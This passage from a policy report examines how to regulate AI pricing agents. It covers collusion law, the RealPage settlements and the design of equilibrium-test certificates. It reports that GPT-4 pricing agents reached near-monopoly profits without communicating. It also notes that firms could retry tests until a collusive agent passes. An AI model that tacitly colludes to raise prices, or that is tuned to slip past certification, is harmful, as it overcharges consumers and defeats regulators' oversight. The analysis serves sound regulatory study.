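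The position paper answers four objections, some more convincingly than others. One is that experiments in such a simple market may not predict anything about real ones. The researchers reply that this objection would rule out all simulation, and that stable competitors and predictable seasons should make collusion easier in real markets. But real sellers also differ in their costs, information and software, and such differences usually lowered prices in the experiments of Keppo and colleagues and of Eschenbaum and colleagues.

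Another objection is that holding software to a stricter standard would be unfair, because people may lawfully follow each other's prices. The researchers argue that the law tolerates this in people only because they find it hard to collude without talking. If software can do so more easily, that is a good reason to revisit the rule. The German petrol study suggests that it can, but does not prove it.

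One of the two remaining objections is that existing law can adapt. The researchers reply that current law depends on evidence of intent or agreement, which these agents may never produce. The other objection is that technical safeguards, market pressure and later monitoring will be enough. The researchers reply that firms have a strong incentive to keep software that raises their profits, and that an authority monitoring prices afterwards could not tell what caused them.

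### The law in late 2026

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The law bars firms from using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), an earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that provision.

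The statute also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. In federal court, a plaintiff generally has to allege facts that exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. In California, the plaintiff now only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. The plaintiff still has to prove the conspiracy later, so two firms whose separate agents learn to keep prices high remain outside the statute unless there is also an agreement or coercion.

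The main US cases concern RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department accused the company of using competing landlords' confidential data and designing its software to align their prices. A federal judge approved a settlement between them in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). A court in Tennessee has since approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in renters' class actions (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

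The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms of its settlement with RealPage. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may not use competitors' nonpublic data when generating recommendations. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Limits on price changes must be symmetrical, so the software can recommend decreases as readily as increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the code.

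A related judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) against the property manager Greystar, already requires a kind of certificate. Before using commercial pricing software from a supplier other than RealPage, Greystar must have the vendor certify that the software meets the rules on data and design. The vendor does not have to certify that the software prices competitively. The GPT-4 agents of Fish and colleagues could probably have met similar rules on data, since they knew nothing about their rival except its public prices, yet some of them earned close to monopoly profits.

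Brambilla (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* that self-learning algorithms expose a gap in Article 101(1)(a) of the EU treaty, because they can coordinate prices without human input or an explicit agreement. The UK's Competition Act 1998 uses almost the same wording, so it raises the same difficulty. Neither prohibition mentions testing pricing software.

None of these US, EU or UK rules requires a simulation test or gives legal weight to passing one. A party to a lawsuit could offer test results as expert evidence, but where liability depends on an agreement, the results might help the defence. If independent agents reach the same high prices in a simulator without communicating, the firms can argue that their agents could have reached those prices in the market without a conspiracy.

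### What a usable certificate would contain

If a future law gave weight to equilibrium tests, a certificate would need enough detail for a court or rival expert to check it.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Game | One-round or repeated, discount factor, length of a round | Grim trigger at 1.925 has a regret of 7.42 in one game and none in the other |
| Agents | Every seller's model version, prompt, memory and settings | A change to any of them creates a new profile |
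| Strategy set | The deviations tested and the method of searching for more | One-round price cuts can miss much more profitable plans |
| Price | The average price and the competitive benchmark | An equilibrium can be competitive or collusive |
| Tolerance ε | Profit per round, and the prices that would pass | A loose tolerance lets high prices through |
| Confidence | Failure probability, number of runs, and whether the tester chose the profile in advance | Picking the best result from many makes it look better than it is |
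| Simulator | Version, demand, costs and rivals' reaction times | Another expert needs them to repeat the test |
| Bias bound Δ | The largest error in the gain from any deviation, with the evidence for it | More runs do not reduce this error |
| Expiry | An end date and the changes that void the certificate | Software, rivals and demand change |

A tolerance is hard to judge without knowing which prices it would allow. The next table shows the gain from undercutting and the number of model calls that would guarantee detecting that gain with 95 per cent confidence, assuming that two language-model sellers in the standard duopoly never react to each other. The number of calls is calculated from Hoeffding's inequality, with ten strategies per seller and a profit range of 30.

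| Price both sellers charge | Collusion Index | Gain per round from undercutting | Model calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 8.8 billion |
| 1.62 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 1.1 billion |
| 1.69 | 0.68 | 1.57 | 220 million |
| 1.925 | 1.00 | 7.42 | 10 million |

With a tolerance of 1, the pair at 1.62 would pass. A smaller tolerance would catch it but require far more computation. It takes much less computation to record the price directly and use the search for deviations only to test whether a high price sustains itself.

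The certificate also has to add the sampling error and the simulator's bias to the measured regret. Suppose that the sellers charge 1.69 and the tester measures a regret of 0.10. An error of 1 per cent of the profit range on each average can add as much as 0.60, and the bias bound Δ adds another 1.50. The real regret could then be as high as 2.20, which is more than the 1.57 that a seller would gain if its rival never reacted. The tester therefore cannot claim that punishment deters undercutting in the real market. Unlimited runs would remove the 0.60, but the remaining bound of 1.60 would still be above 1.57.

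The confidence level covers only the sampling error. If a field study supports the bias bound with 95 per cent confidence, and the simulation result also has 95 per cent confidence, the chance that both hold is at least 90 per cent. If the bias bound is an expert's judgement, the certifier should disclose this in the certificate and present the result as conditional on the bound.

A certificate for a whole profile lapses when any seller changes its agent, which is a problem for a firm that cannot control its rivals. Testing an agent against many kinds of rival, as the position paper suggests, would help. With ten possible rival agents and ten strategies for the certified seller, there are 100 profiles, each with one profit to estimate. By Hoeffding's formula, an error of 1 per cent requires about 41,500 runs per profile, or 4.1 million in total, compared with 635,000 to certify a single profile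 of the duopoly. The result covers only one seller's regret, so it does not establish an equilibrium, but it remains valid if the rival switches to another agent on the list.

### The burden of proof and false alarms

Under Harrington's ban, an authority would have to prove that an agent has a prohibited property, whereas the certification proposal would require the firm to prove that its agent prices competitively. This difference matters most when a test is inconclusive. If the burden is on the authority, the agent stays in use, and a firm benefits from software that is slow or erratic and therefore expensive to test. A firm that bears the burden has to pay for more runs, which is harder for a small seller than for a large one.

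An authority that had to prove collusion in the strict sense would have to show both that prices are high and that no seller could gain by deviating, while the firm could rebut the case by showing a single profitable deviation. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment, at least one agent had such a deviation. Almost every firm using that software could therefore have argued that its agent was incompetent rather than collusive. Certification based on the price level removes this defence, but it also blocks agents that are not colluding.

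Harrington measures the quality of a test by its likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(fail | collusive) / Pr(fail | competitive).

Suppose a test fails 90 per cent of collusive agents and 5 per cent of competitive ones, so that a collusive agent is 18 times as likely to fail. If an authority tests 1,000 agents, of which 100 are collusive, the test correctly fails 90 of those and wrongly fails 45 of the other 900, so a third of the failures are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 are collusive, false alarms make up about 85 per cent of the failures.

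Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. Write s for the share of agents that are collusive, H for the harm avoided by blocking a collusive agent and E for the loss from blocking a competitive one. Blocking every agent that fails does more good than harm if

LR > (1 − s) · E / (s · H).

If a false alarm costs as much as the harm from a collusive agent, the ratio must exceed 9 when one agent in ten is collusive, and 99 when one in a hundred is. A test with a ratio of 18 is good enough when one agent in ten is collusive. When one in a hundred is, the test is good enough only if a false alarm costs less than about 18 per cent of the harm from a collusive agent. Harrington includes in the cost of a false alarm the loss of benefits from software that adjusts prices quickly to demand. These benefits could be large for an airline and small for a shop whose costs and sales hardly change.

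Nobody yet knows these error rates for real pricing agents. The failure probability in a PAC guarantee is not a substitute for them because it covers only sampling error.

Firms could also try again after a failure. If a collusive agent has a 10 per cent chance of passing, a firm that submits ten slightly different prompts has a 65 per cent chance of at least one pass, assuming the results are independent. An authority would therefore need a record of every attempt, including tests firms ran privately before applying.
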